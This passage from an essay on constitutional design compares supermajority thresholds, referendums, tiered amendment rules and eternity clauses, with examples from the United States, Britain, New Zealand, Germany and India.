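A supermajority requirement makes change harder because a majority must win over some of its opponents. It protects any group large enough to block a change, whatever that group wants to defend. Its main weakness is that legislatures apply it to seats rather than voters. In Hungary's 2010 election, the winning alliance took about 53 percent of the party-list vote and 68 percent of the seats, so it met a two-thirds requirement without any support from outside the alliance.

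Drafters can make amendment harder by requiring several bodies to agree. Suppose a parliament has two chambers of 100 members and an amendment needs two thirds of each. Then 34 members of either chamber, 17 percent of all legislators, can block it. The second chamber adds the most protection when voters elect it at a different time or by a different method. The number of bodies hardly matters if one party controls them all. Albert notes that amendment becomes easier as power concentrates in a single party that wants the change.

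### Referendums and second votes

A referendum takes the final decision away from the politicians who proposed the change. This partly addresses Madison's worry about legislators judging their own case, although the government usually still chooses the question and the date.

Some federations require a double majority to amend their constitutions. In Australia, an amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in at least four of the six states. In 1977, 62 percent of voters approved a proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament together, but it failed because it carried only three states. A referendum prevents representatives from changing the constitution without majority support, and the state requirement also protects regional minorities from the majority.

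Requiring two votes with an election between them imposes a delay, and of all the devices it best fits the story of Ulysses. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by simple majority, but it must pass the same text twice with a general election in between, and the proposal must normally be introduced at least nine months before that election. A government acting in a panic, or one that has just won an unusual landslide, therefore has to face the voters before the change takes effect. A majority that keeps winning elections can still get its way, so no minority has a permanent veto.

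The Dutch rule described earlier also requires a two-thirds majority at the second vote. The Swedish rule is easier to satisfy and gives less protection against a party that stays popular through two elections. Voters may also pay little attention to the pending amendment, since they are choosing a government and usually care more about prices or hospitals.

### Different rules for different provisions

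A constitution with a single amendment threshold must apply it to everything from the wording of an official title to the independence of the courts. Canada's Constitution Act of 1982 and South Africa's constitution of 1996 instead set different thresholds for different provisions.

| Country | What would change | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The monarchy, the composition of the Supreme Court, the amendment rules themselves | Parliament and all ten provinces |
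| Canada | Most other matters that concern the whole federation | Parliament and seven provinces with at least half of the provinces' population |
| Canada | Matters that concern only some provinces | Parliament and those provinces |
| Canada | Most internal matters of the federal government and parliament | Parliament alone |
| South Africa | The founding values and the rule that protects them | 75 percent of the National Assembly and six of nine provinces |
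| South Africa | The Bill of Rights | Two thirds of the National Assembly and six of nine provinces |
| South Africa | Most other provisions | Two thirds of the National Assembly, plus six provinces if the change affects provincial interests |

In *Tiered Constitutional Design* (2018), the legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau argue that an amendment threshold low enough for ordinary repairs also lets a government weaken courts and elections. They see tiered thresholds as a way out, because drafters can reserve the highest threshold for a few provisions. In South Africa, for example, the African National Congress held 279 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly after the 2004 election. That was enough to meet the two-thirds threshold of 267 seats, but not the threshold of 300 for changing the constitution's founding values.

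Tiered amendment rules protect only what the drafters thought to put in the higher tiers. If the top tier covers judicial independence but a simple majority sets the number of judges, a government can add enough judges to control the court without amending the protected clause. Drafters can also put too much in the top tier. If they fill it with ordinary policy, mistakes in that policy become hard to correct.

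Both countries put the rule for changing the top tier inside the top tier. By contrast, until 2000 California required a two-thirds vote for certain local school bonds and taxes but let a statewide ballot measure change that requirement by simple majority. Barberà and Jackson (2000) recount in *Choosing How to Choose* that Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55 percent and passed with 53.4 percent of the vote, too small a share to meet either threshold.

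### Thirteen states and 4.4 percent

Article V of the US Constitution combines supermajorities with several veto players. Congress proposes an amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Two thirds of the state legislatures can instead make Congress call a convention to propose amendments, but they have never done so. Three quarters of the states, or 38, must then ratify the amendment, so any 13 can block it by doing nothing.

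The thirteen least populous states, which together could block an amendment, had 14.6 million of the fifty states' 330.8 million inhabitants in the 2020 census, or 4.4 percent. They are Wyoming, Vermont, Alaska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Delaware, Montana, Rhode Island, Maine, New Hampshire, Hawaii, West Virginia and Idaho. All thirteen have two-chamber legislatures, and an amendment fails in a state if either chamber rejects it. A party can win most of a chamber's seats with bare majorities in just over half of the districts, which takes little more than a quarter of the votes if the districts are equal in size. In theory, therefore, legislators who represent the choice of little more than 1 percent of Americans could block an amendment.

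These thirteen states are unlikely to act together, since they include Vermont and Wyoming, which rarely agree. A coalition of states that vote for the same party is more realistic, though it would represent somewhat more people. The thirteen least populous states that voted Republican in the 2024 presidential election hold 7.5 percent of the population, and the thirteen least populous that voted Democratic hold 12.6 percent. Either group could block any amendment that the other party wanted.

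Because ratification under Article V counts states rather than people, it can also favour a minority that wants change. The 38 least populous states hold 40 percent of the population, and they could ratify an amendment even if the other twelve states, with 60 percent, opposed it. The main protection against this is the two-thirds vote in the House of Representatives, where seats are allocated by population.

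Canada's general amendment rule requires the agreement of provinces with at least half of the population, so provinces that represent a minority cannot change the constitution on their own. But the rule does little to prevent a small minority from blocking change. The four smallest provinces, which held 6.5 percent of the provinces' population in the 2021 census, can stop an amendment under the general rule. Prince Edward Island, with 0.4 percent, can by itself block any amendment that requires all ten provinces to agree.

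Article V may also have become harder to satisfy as the country grew. Albert cites an estimate by Dixon that ratification by 31 of today's 50 states, or 62 percent, would be about as difficult as ratification by ten of the original thirteen. But the effect of adding states depends on how popular an amendment is. If each state independently has a 70 percent chance of ratifying, the chance of getting at least ten of 13 states is 42 percent, and the chance of getting at least 38 of 50 is 22 percent. If each state's chance is 80 percent, those figures rise to 75 and 81 percent, so ratification is slightly easier in the larger union. More states make the result more predictable, which hurts proposals with moderately strong support and helps those with very strong support. Real states follow party lines and influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

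Albert calls the US Constitution "constructively unamendable", meaning that the law allows amendments but current politics makes them practically impossible. He attributes this to high thresholds combined with deep party divisions. The thresholds were the same a century ago, when the states ratified four amendments in less than a decade and some observers thought the Constitution was too easy to amend.

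### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of deciding

Buchanan and Tullock offer a general method for choosing a threshold. They imagine a person who must pick a voting rule before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. She expects two kinds of cost. External costs are what she will lose when others make decisions against her interests. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, plus the value of good bargains that fall through.

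A person's external cost Cᵢ and decision cost Dᵢ both depend on Nₐ, the number of people out of N who must agree. Cᵢ falls as Nₐ rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because the person can then veto anything that would harm her. Dᵢ rises with Nₐ, very steeply as Nₐ approaches N. When few people need to agree, the others can replace a member who demands too much for his vote. Under unanimity they can't replace anyone, so each member can hold out for the whole gain. The best rule sets Nₐ at the value that minimizes Cᵢ + Dᵢ.

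As a simple example, suppose q is the share who must agree, external costs are a(1 − q)² and decision costs are bq². The total is smallest when q = a/(a + b). The best threshold is therefore one half if the two kinds of cost have equal weight (a = b), two thirds if a is twice b, and three quarters if a is three times b. With a = 200 and b = 100, the total cost is 75 at one half, 67 at two thirds, 69 at three quarters and 100 at unanimity. Requiring three quarters instead of two thirds raises the total by only about 3% here, while requiring unanimity raises it by 50%.

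Buchanan and Tullock argue on economic grounds for tiered rules, with higher thresholds for decisions that could take away property or basic rights. They also find nothing special about simple majority. It would be the best rule across many kinds of decision only if one of the curves bent sharply at the halfway point, and they think anyone who believes in such a bend should have to prove it. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they add that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort.

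That conclusion depends on how one counts the harm done by existing rules. Unanimity protects people against new decisions, but it also lets anyone who profits from an old injustice block its removal. The model can count this harm as a decision cost, the loss from a worthwhile agreement that is never reached, but then the decision-cost curve may be very high for people whom the present rules treat badly. Buchanan and Tullock also say that their analysis has little relevance where a society divides into fixed groups and one of them has a clear advantage when the rules are made. The United States of 1787 was such a society, since enslaved people had no vote on the provisions that protected the slave trade.

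### Voting rules that survive a vote on themselves

Buchanan and Tullock leave open how a group should choose the rule for choosing rules, and assume unanimity at that stage. Barberà and Jackson take up the problem by asking which voting rules would survive if voters could use them to change the voting rules.

In one model of how groups choose voting rules, a change passes if at least s of n voters support it. A rule s is self-stable if fewer than s voters prefer any given alternative. Each voter knows the probability that she will favour change when an issue comes up, and she prefers the rule most likely to produce the outcome she will then want. Voters who are more likely than others to want change prefer lower thresholds. Only the differences between voters matter, so if everybody has the same probability of favouring change, even 1 percent, they all prefer simple majority, because each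 is more likely to be on the larger side of any split.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of five voters each have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, a fourth has a 3/8 chance and a fifth has a 3/16 chance. Their preferred thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 votes. If the threshold is 4, the first four voters can lower it to 3. At 3, the first three voters can lower it to 2. At 2, the last two voters can raise it back to 3, so the threshold can alternate between 2 and 3 indefinitely. Thresholds of 1 and 5 aren't self-stable either, because every voter wants to move away from them.

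The group can keep its voting rule stable by setting a separate threshold for changing it. Suppose ordinary decisions take 3 votes and changing that number takes 4. Three voters would like to lower it to 2 and one would like to raise it to 4, but neither side has 4 votes, so the rule stays. Barberà and Jackson prove that every group in their model has a self-stable pair of thresholds, meaning that no alternative voting rule would get enough votes to replace the current one. Simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity to change the voting rule, is always self-stable.

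A two-thirds requirement doesn't always protect a voting rule from change. Barberà and Jackson describe a group of 16 in which five voters almost never want change and eleven almost always do. Ordinary decisions take 9 votes, and changing that threshold takes two thirds, or 11 votes. All eleven prefer a lower threshold and have exactly enough votes to get it. If changing the rule took 12 votes, they would fail. A supermajority requirement protects the voting rule only when it is larger than the biggest group that wants to change it, and drafters can't know how large that group will be.

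Self-stability is also not evidence that a rule is good. Barberà and Jackson say they want to explain which constitutions last, without judging which are better. Their model leaves out the reasons a group might later need to correct its voting rule. Requiring unanimity to change the rule makes simple majority self-stable in every group, but the same requirement made the Articles of Confederation impossible to fix lawfully.

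## The case for leaving all rules to ordinary majorities

People who expect to make mistakes have reason to keep the power to correct them. In *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg uses this argument to conclude that democracies gain little by making laws they cannot change. The book's *Introduction* defines entrenchment as the use of irrevocable laws, which is narrower than the usual meaning and makes eternity clauses her main target. In a later book, *Counting the Many*, she argues that constitutional government can also do without supermajorities.

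### Keeping the power to correct mistakes

The chapter *Fallibility and Foundations in the U.S. Constitution*, in *Democracy and Legal Change*, describes how the American framers discussed amendment in terms of their own fallibility. They expected the new Constitution to contain errors and wanted later generations to be able to learn from them and repair them.

The framers nevertheless chose supermajorities, so their example supports having an amendment procedure but doesn't show that it should be easy. The majority that amends a rule can also be wrong. Majoritarians can answer that a later simple majority can undo a simple majority's mistake, whereas a mistake in an entrenched rule takes more votes to undo.

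This answer is weaker when a mistake does damage that repeal can't reverse. In *Constitutionalism without Supermajorities*, Schwartzberg credits Condorcet with the best argument for supermajorities, that they make sense when acting wrongly is much worse than failing to act. A jury, for example, should need more votes to convict than to acquit.

Suppose five people vote on proposed changes, half of which are improvements, and each person judges a proposal correctly 60 percent of the time. If a change needs three votes to pass, the group adopts 32 percent of the bad changes and rejects 32 percent of the good ones. If it needs four, the group adopts only 9 percent of the bad changes but rejects 66 percent of the good ones. The higher threshold is better only if adopting a bad change does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That condition is plausible for a change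 that would be hard to reverse, but less so for one that the same five people could repeal next year.

Schwartzberg also objects to what people have used entrenchment to protect. In the book's *Conclusion*, she describes entrenchment's legacy as in large part the protection of "the narrowly instrumental and the manifestly unjust". The American slave trade clause is one example. She adds that entrenchment at best moves change from legislatures to courts, since judges can reinterpret a text that nobody can amend. According to Brettschneider's (2008) review, she also worries that people stop taking an active part in politics when crucial questions are closed to debate.

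Supermajority rules can block new rights and reforms as easily as they protect old ones. In 2005, British Columbia held a referendum on a new voting system designed by a citizens' assembly. According to Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many*, the proposal won 57.7 percent of the vote and carried 77 of 79 districts, but failed because the government had required 60 percent. The book also describes how 52.3 percent of California's voters took away same-sex couples' right to marry in 2008. Schwartzberg accepts that majorities can do this kind of harm, but she doubts that supermajority rules are the remedy, because they can't ensure that vulnerable minorities get the veto. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, a minority of 10 percent can't block a measure on its own.

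### Changeable laws in Athens

The ancient Athenians saw being able to change their laws as a defining feature of their democracy. Schwartzberg (2007), in *Innovation and Democracy*, argues that they mostly chose to keep their laws changeable even after the disasters of the late fifth century BCE, when Athens lost a long war with Sparta and oligarchs twice took power. Carugati and Ober, in *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens*, count at least 180 years of Athenian democracy, so changeable laws were compatible with a long-lasting democracy.

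The Athenians sometimes forbade changes, even on pain of death, but only to certain financial decrees, alliances and treaties, never to the laws that regulated the democracy itself. In *Athenian Democracy and Legal Change* (2004), Schwartzberg explains that Athens's reputation for reversing its decisions made it a difficult ally, and that entrenchment made its promises more credible.

The historian Thucydides describes one such financial decree. In 431 BCE the Athenians set aside a thousand talents of silver and set the death penalty for anyone who proposed spending it, except to defend the city against an attack by sea. When their ally Chios revolted in 412, the Athenians first cancelled the penalty and then voted to spend the money. The decree had preserved the reserve for nineteen years, but it couldn't stop an assembly willing to cancel the penalty first.

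Athens is weaker evidence for letting an assembly change anything in a single vote. After democracy returned in 403, the Athenians complicated the procedure for changing laws. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why do democracies decay?* notes that by the start of the fourth century a court could reverse any decision of the assembly, but the assembly could not reverse a court. These courts were large panels of citizens who also decided by simple majority, so the Athenians had added a second review without giving a minority a veto.

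### Giving every vote the same weight

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority decision as fair. In an article on why courts decide by bare majority, Waldron (2014) sets out four conditions that a vote between two options should meet. The vote should settle the question, favour neither option in advance, give each vote as much weight as possible in the direction it was cast, and give no person's vote more weight than another's. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority rule meets all four.

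A supermajority requirement fails the neutrality condition because it favours the existing rule. When 34 members block a repeal that 66 want, as in the earlier example, each vote to keep the rule counts for almost as much as two votes to end it. Waldron doesn't reject all such requirements. Nebraska requires five of its seven supreme court judges to agree to strike down a statute, and he calls this "by no means a silly position". His argument for neutrality is strongest for citizens and their representatives, who have a claim to equal treatment that judges may not have.

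A defender of supermajorities can reply that these rules favour an option rather than a person, since anyone who votes for the existing rule gets the extra weight. But the people who benefit from that rule usually know who they are. A two-thirds requirement for land reform helps landowners whether or not the text mentions them. *Counting the Many* treats this advantage as a failure of equal respect, because a democracy should presume that its citizens' judgments have equal merit.

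Waldron also rejects the comparison with Ulysses at the mast. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he argues that citizens who want to change a constitutional right may disagree with its framers about what justice requires. Their opponents can't call that disagreement a passing madness without assuming that the framers were right. If judges settle such questions instead, they also decide by majority vote, often five to four.

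Even so, a majority in parliament may represent a minority of voters. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 63 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule distinguishes majority rule in the large sense, in which national majorities hold decisive power through elections, from a simple majority vote inside an institution. Sparta was an oligarchy, but its five ephors, who were senior magistrates, decided by majority vote. Waldron's case for equal votes supports majority decisions in parliament only to the extent that seats reflect votes.

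### No Parliament can bind the next

Britain comes closest to applying the majoritarian view to a whole constitution. Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament can make or repeal any law by its ordinary procedure, and no Parliament can bind its successors. If two Acts conflict, the courts apply the later one.

The Court of Appeal applied this rule in 1934 in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health*. Under a 1919 Act on compensation for land, conflicting provisions would have no effect, but a housing Act of 1925 set different terms. The owners argued that the earlier Act still governed their compensation. The court disagreed, holding that Parliament could not stop a later Parliament from repealing its legislation, whether expressly or by implication. In 2002 a judge added in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* that Parliament must use clear words to repeal statutes of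 constitutional importance. This requirement makes accidental repeal less likely, but an ordinary majority can still repeal those statutes.

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 tested how much a written threshold could achieve under this doctrine. The Act assured the Liberal Democrats, the smaller party in a coalition with the Conservatives, that the prime minister would not call an election at a moment that suited only him. It set elections every five years. An earlier election required either a motion supported by two thirds of all 650 seats in the House of Commons (434 votes), or a successful vote of no confidence followed by two weeks in which no new government won the House's confidence.

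Theresa May easily cleared the threshold in 2017, by 522 votes to 13, because the Labour opposition also wanted an election. Boris Johnson had no majority in 2019 and failed three times in two months. His best result was 299 votes to 70. Because the threshold was two-thirds of all seats, Labour could block him mainly by abstaining. The day after the third defeat, his government introduced a bill naming 12 December as election day, which needed only more votes in favour than against. Labour had by then decided to support an election, and the Commons passed the bill by 438 to 20, which would have met the two-thirds threshold too.

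The Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019 left the 2011 Act in force, and Parliament repealed that Act by ordinary majority in 2022, giving prime ministers back control over the timing of elections. Only one of the three elections held under the 2011 Act took place on schedule. A majoritarian can point out that both main parties had promised repeal in 2019, and that no minority could keep a rule they both disliked. But repeal also gave the party in government a power that the Act had taken away to make elections fairer. The two-thirds rule constrained the government while Labour was unwilling to support an election, but only until a majority was ready to legislate.

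### New Zealand's reserved provisions

New Zealand's parliament has tried to protect a few electoral rules more directly. Section 268 of its Electoral Act 1993 covers six provisions, including the length of the parliamentary term, the voting age, the secret ballot and the method of drawing districts. Changing any of them requires the support of either 75 percent of all members or a majority of voters in a referendum.

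Section 268 is not on its own list of protected provisions. In a parliament of 120, it takes 90 members to change the voting age, but 61 could repeal section 268 and then change the voting age by simple majority. Lawyers call this single entrenchment. Under double entrenchment, the special procedure also protects the clause that creates it. New Zealand's legislators left out this protection when they adopted the original version in 1956 because they doubted that they could bind their successors. No parliament has used the loophole. The Supreme Court has not decided whether courts would enforce section 268, though it has indicated that legal opinion now leans towards enforcement.

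Double entrenchment held in New South Wales. In 1929 its parliament required a referendum to abolish its upper house and applied the same requirement to repealing that rule. A new government tried to repeal the rule and abolish the house without a referendum, and in 1932 the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, held that it could not. The court relied on a British statute that had higher authority than the New South Wales parliament, and the Parliament in London was subject to no such higher law.

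New Zealand's voting age shows how even a narrow set of protected rules can block reform. In 2022, the country's Supreme Court declared that a voting age of 18 was inconsistent with the right to be free from age discrimination. The government proposed lowering it to 16, but the main opposition party opposed this, so the plan could not get the 75 percent vote it needed in Parliament and the government dropped it for national elections.

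Later in the same month as that ruling, Labour and the Greens used a late amendment to entrench public ownership of water services, so that changing the provision would require the votes of 60 percent of members. Parliament's rules require an entrenchment proposal to win the same majority it would impose, and the two parties together held just over 60 percent of the seats. Legal scholars objected that the clause would entrench a disputed policy alongside the rules for elections, and parliament removed it within weeks. The coalition that won the 2023 election opposed the whole water scheme and repealed it with 68 of 123 seats. If the clause had remained and the courts had enforced it, the coalition would have been six votes short of the 60 percent it needed.

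### Letting legislatures entrench statutes

In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that American legislatures should be free to bind their successors by statute, and that nothing in the US Constitution forbids it. They point out that legislatures already limit what later ones can do, for example by borrowing money, signing contracts or confirming judges who serve for life. They think entrenchment can be useful for the same reason it was useful to Athens. A company deciding whether to build a power station may want assurance that the tax rules won't change as soon as it has spent the money.

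Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes a legal argument against entrenching statutes that John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport made in 1995. If a statute could stop later legislatures from acting, it would work like a constitutional amendment, yet Article V gives the only procedures for adopting one. A Senate rule prohibiting tax increases, for example, would have the same effect as a constitutional ban on them. The argument depends on a higher law with its own amendment procedure, so it can't settle whether entrenching statutes would be wise in a country without one.

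The comparison with debts and contracts is also imperfect. A government that breaks a contract usually has to pay compensation, but it can still change its policy. An entrenched statute would prevent a later majority from changing the policy, even if that majority were willing to pay compensation.

A more practical concern, which lies behind Seip's remark, is that a party about to leave office would use this power to bind others. Posner and Vermeule reply that legislatures can abuse any power, and that nobody has shown this one to be especially dangerous. But the next majority can repeal most laws passed in bad faith, and entrenchment would remove that remedy.

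McGinnis and Rappaport later proposed allowing entrenchment only when a measure passes by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. *Stifled by supermajorities*, by Reding, observes that the two-thirds rules for raising taxes in California and Washington State would have failed this test, since fewer than two thirds of voters approved them. The test would prevent a bare majority from imposing a threshold it couldn't meet. But New Zealand's water clause met the test, because its sponsors chose a threshold they could reach.

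### When a majority abolishes the next election

If a simple majority can change every rule, it can cancel the next election, and a later majority would then have no election in which to reverse that decision. In 1716, a British Parliament elected for no more than three years passed an Act allowing itself to sit for seven. Parliament also postponed elections during both world wars, though elections resumed afterwards.

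Schwartzberg (2007), in *Protecting Democracy and Dignity in Postwar Germany*, calls Germany the hardest case for her argument, because many people blame the Weimar Republic's flexible constitution for helping Hitler to power. She thinks this account is incomplete. Weimar's constitution required two thirds of the votes for an amendment, and the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, passed by 444 votes to 94. The Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist members and posted armed men around the vote. The supermajority rule therefore failed against a party willing to use force, though such a rule could still stop a government that has 55 percent of the seats and obeys the law.

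Defenders of majority rule can also protect elections without supermajorities. Under Britain's Parliament Act 1911, the elected House of Commons can override the House of Lords on most bills, but not on one that extends Parliament's life beyond five years. In a 2005 case, *Jackson v Attorney General*, several judges said the Commons could not get around this exception by first using its override to delete it, although Lord Bingham thought it could. *Counting the Many* recommends what Schwartzberg calls complex-majoritarian institutions, which give citizens time to deliberate before a majority decides. Sweden's two votes with an election between them would fit that description.

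Another answer is to make an exception for elections. A majority that cancels the next election denies future majorities the power it has just used, so someone who values majority rule has reason to forbid it. *Counting the Many* allows that extra protection may be justified for a small set of civil and political rights that people need to form and express judgments. But any exception gives up the claim that ordinary majorities should be able to change every rule, and someone must decide which rules it covers. Governments that rewrote the rules to stay in power have often kept holding elections while changing the districts, the courts or the rules for the press. Protecting only the date of the election and the right to vote would leave those methods available, while protecting more rules would give minorities a veto over more of the ordinary law.

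## The case for putting a core beyond amendment

An institution can put a few of its rules beyond the reach of any majority, however large. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, does this for a short list of principles. Parliament can amend most of the text with the support of two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, its elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. But Article 79(3) prohibits amendments that affect the listed principles, even if both chambers vote for them unanimously.

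### What Article 79(3) protects

The article bars any amendment that would affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. In the translation published by Legislationline, Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable and requires all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all state authority comes from the people. It also binds the legislature to the constitution, and the government and courts to the law.

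The list covers Articles 1 and 20, but not the eighteen articles between them. Parliament can therefore amend the guarantees of free speech and asylum, as long as it leaves dignity and democracy intact. It restricted the right to asylum in this way in 1993.

The drafters were responding to the Enabling Act of 1933, which had passed with the two-thirds majority the Weimar constitution required. Most leading Weimar lawyers had believed that such a majority could change anything. Carl Schmitt disagreed. According to *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017), he distinguished a country's fundamental political decisions, such as the choice of a republic, from the individual provisions of its constitution. He thought an amending majority could rewrite the provisions but could not turn the republic into a monarchy. Schmitt joined the Nazi party within weeks of the Enabling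 Act and defended the Act in print.

It is doubtful that an eternity clause would have stopped Hitler. The Enabling Act had a protected core of its own, since it told the government to leave both chambers of parliament and the president's powers intact. The government abolished the upper chamber in February 1934, and Hitler took over the presidency that August. What the drafters of 1949 could realistically hope for was to deny a future dictatorship the appearance of legality, so that judges and officials who obey lawful orders would have grounds to refuse. (The record of such clauses against incumbents is mixed.)

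Germany's Constitutional Court has read the article narrowly. In 1970 it considered an amendment that let the state tap people's telephones without telling them and replaced their access to the courts with review by a body that parliament appoints. Five of the eight judges upheld the amendment, reasoning that parliament may modify a protected principle for good reasons as long as it does not abandon the principle. The other three thought the amendment breached the protected core.

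### India's basic structure doctrine

India's constitution has no eternity clause. Parliament can amend it if two thirds of the members voting in each house, and a majority of that house's total membership, vote in favour. Some amendments also need the agreement of half the state legislatures. But in *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Parliament cannot use its amending power to destroy the constitution's "basic structure".

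The case began when the head of a Hindu monastery challenged land reform laws in the state of Kerala. It grew into a test of several amendments that Parliament had passed to overcome earlier judgments, one of which had put fundamental rights beyond amendment. Thirteen judges heard it and split seven to six. The majority accepted that Parliament may amend any provision, including fundamental rights, but held that the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to destroy its identity. They upheld most of what Parliament had done but struck down a clause that stopped courts from examining whether a law served the social policy it claimed to.

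The judges did not agree on what the basic structure contains. Chief Justice Sikri named the supremacy of the constitution, its republican and democratic form, its secular character, the separation of powers and federalism. Justice Khanna, whose opinion was decisive, quoted the German scholar Dietrich Conrad's statement that an amending body cannot change "the fundamental pillars supporting its constitutional authority". Roznai credits Conrad's early writing with much influence on the Indian doctrine.

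A court applying the basic structure doctrine can review an amendment that met every procedural requirement. It asks which feature of the constitution the amendment touches, whether that feature belongs to the basic structure, and whether the amendment destroys the feature or only adjusts it. If a bare majority of the bench finds that the amendment destroys a basic feature, the court can declare it void, even though two thirds of both houses voted for it. The earlier text then stays in force.

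Parliament tried to end the doctrine in 1976 with an amendment that declared its amending power unlimited and barred courts from questioning any amendment. In *Minerva Mills v Union of India* (1980), the Supreme Court struck this down too. It held that the limits on Parliament's amending power were part of the basic structure, so Parliament could not use that power to remove them. Courts in several other countries have since adopted versions of the doctrine. *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?* (Landau, Dixon and Roznai, 2019) calls it a highly successful though still controversial export.

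### Amendment as a delegated power

Written eternity clauses have also spread. Roznai finds them in 17 percent of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent between 1945 and 1988, and 53 percent between 1989 and 2013. These figures measure only how popular the clauses are, and they count a clause that protects a state religion the same as one that protects elections.

Roznai argues that a court can strike down an amendment without contradiction because the amendment, though it becomes part of the constitution, does not have the same rank as the rule it conflicts with. If the two had equal rank, lawyers would normally apply the later one, which is the amendment. Roznai builds on a distinction that the French writer Sieyès drew during the Revolution between the power to make a constitution, which belongs to the nation, and the powers that a constitution creates, such as those of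 a parliament. Roznai places the amending power between the two. The people use what he calls primary constituent power to make a constitution, and they delegate a secondary power to whoever may amend it.

Roznai compares the amending body to a trustee, who controls property but must use it for the purposes its owner set. A trustee must obey written restrictions, which explains why an eternity clause overrides a later amendment that conflicts with it. Roznai also derives unwritten limits. The amending body may not destroy the constitution that gives it authority, and it may not remove the constitution's basic principles, because that would replace the constitution rather than amend it. It must also act in good faith, which may rule out passing an ordinary law as an amendment just to keep judges from reviewing it. These limits don't bind the people, who may still make a new constitution.

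The weak point of this theory is its assumption that the people chose the original constitution. Delegates from the state parliaments drafted Germany's Basic Law under Allied occupation, and those parliaments approved it without a referendum. Roznai acknowledges that outside powers imposed some constitutions, including Germany's and Japan's. If the people never made the original decision, it is hard to see why an amending body should count as their trustee, or why the founding text should outrank an amendment that voters later approve in a referendum.

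The unwritten limits also protect bad constitutions. Hungary left communism in 1989 by amending its 1949 constitution so heavily that little of the old system remained, and Chile's return to democracy also relied on amending the dictatorship's constitution. A court that strictly enforced the identity of those constitutions would have had to defend the regimes that wrote them. Roznai points out that both transitions suffered for their continuity with the past, citing the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who preferred a clean break. But amendment also let the old rulers give up power without the gap in lawful government that Madison feared. Whether a core deserves protection must therefore depend on what is in it, so the theory of delegation is not enough to decide the question.

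### What people have made unamendable

In his interview with Leviton, Albert gives the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina as the first example of a constitution meant to be unamendable. He attributes the 1669 text to the philosopher John Locke, then secretary to the colony's owners, though historians dispute how much of it Locke wrote. It created a hereditary nobility, gave slaveholders absolute power over the people they enslaved, and was to remain unalterable for ever. It also banned all commentary on its provisions. Ordinary laws were to lapse after a hundred years, a sunset clause meant to keep them from piling up and gradually shifting the constitution's foundations. The owners issued several revised versions by 1698, and the colony's assembly never accepted any of them.

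The American framers made two clauses of their constitution unamendable, but only until 1808. One kept Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. The other required any capitation tax, a fixed sum per head, to follow the census, which counted an enslaved person as three fifths of a free one. That rule kept Congress from taxing slavery out of existence. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The end date limited how long the mistake lasted but did nothing for its victims in the meantime, including the roughly 40,000 Africans shipped to South Carolina in the last four years.

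In 1861, as Southern states were leaving the Union, Congress tried to protect slavery permanently. Two thirds of both houses approved the Corwin amendment, which would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Abraham Lincoln said at his inauguration that he had no objection to it. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant, and in 1865 the states ratified an amendment that abolished slavery.

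Roznai argues that the Corwin amendment could not have bound anyone permanently. In his view, only the people as founders can limit the amending power, so an amendment cannot make itself unamendable, and the body that passed it can later repeal it. The same reasoning applies to the eternity clauses that France added by amendment in 1884 and Bangladesh in 2011. But it makes a clause's binding force depend on who wrote it. If the framers had put the Corwin amendment's text into the original constitution of 1787, Roznai's theory would let it bind every later Congress, and abolishing slavery lawfully would have required a new founding of the country.

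### Suteu and Albert against eternity clauses

The legal scholar Silvia Suteu thinks the case for eternity clauses relies too heavily on Germany and India. In IACL-AIDC Blog's *Author Interview* about her 2021 book, she says that many of these clauses protect the dominant group's idea of the nation. Turkey's clauses protect secularism, territorial integrity and the official language, and have supported repeated bans on Kurdish parties. Romania's protect the official language and define the state as "national". In *Unamendability and Exclusion* (2018), Suteu argues that this placed a nationalist project at the centre of an otherwise liberal constitution. After conflicts or dictatorships, negotiators have also used such clauses to secure amnesties and immunities, without which some groups might not have accepted a constitution.

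She also objects that courts use unamendability to block reasonable reforms. In India, a group of senior judges chooses new judges. In 2014 Parliament voted to give the choice to a commission of three judges, the law minister and two eminent citizens. Nobody in either house voted against the amendment, and more than half of the state legislatures ratified it. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck it down by four votes to one, holding that judicial independence is part of the basic structure. The judges were ruling on their own power to appoint judges, a conflict of interest like the one Madison worried about when legislators judge their own conduct.

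Such a mistake is very hard to correct because it can't be amended in the ordinary way. Suteu considers revolution too damaging a way to correct it where the constitution is already fragile. But according to Pozsár-Szentmiklósy (2025), in *Review of Silvia Suteu, Eternity Clauses in Democratic Constitutionalism*, she also finds that eternity clauses are most common and most needed in such places. The countries that most need protection from their politicians may therefore be the least able to survive an error in the protected text.

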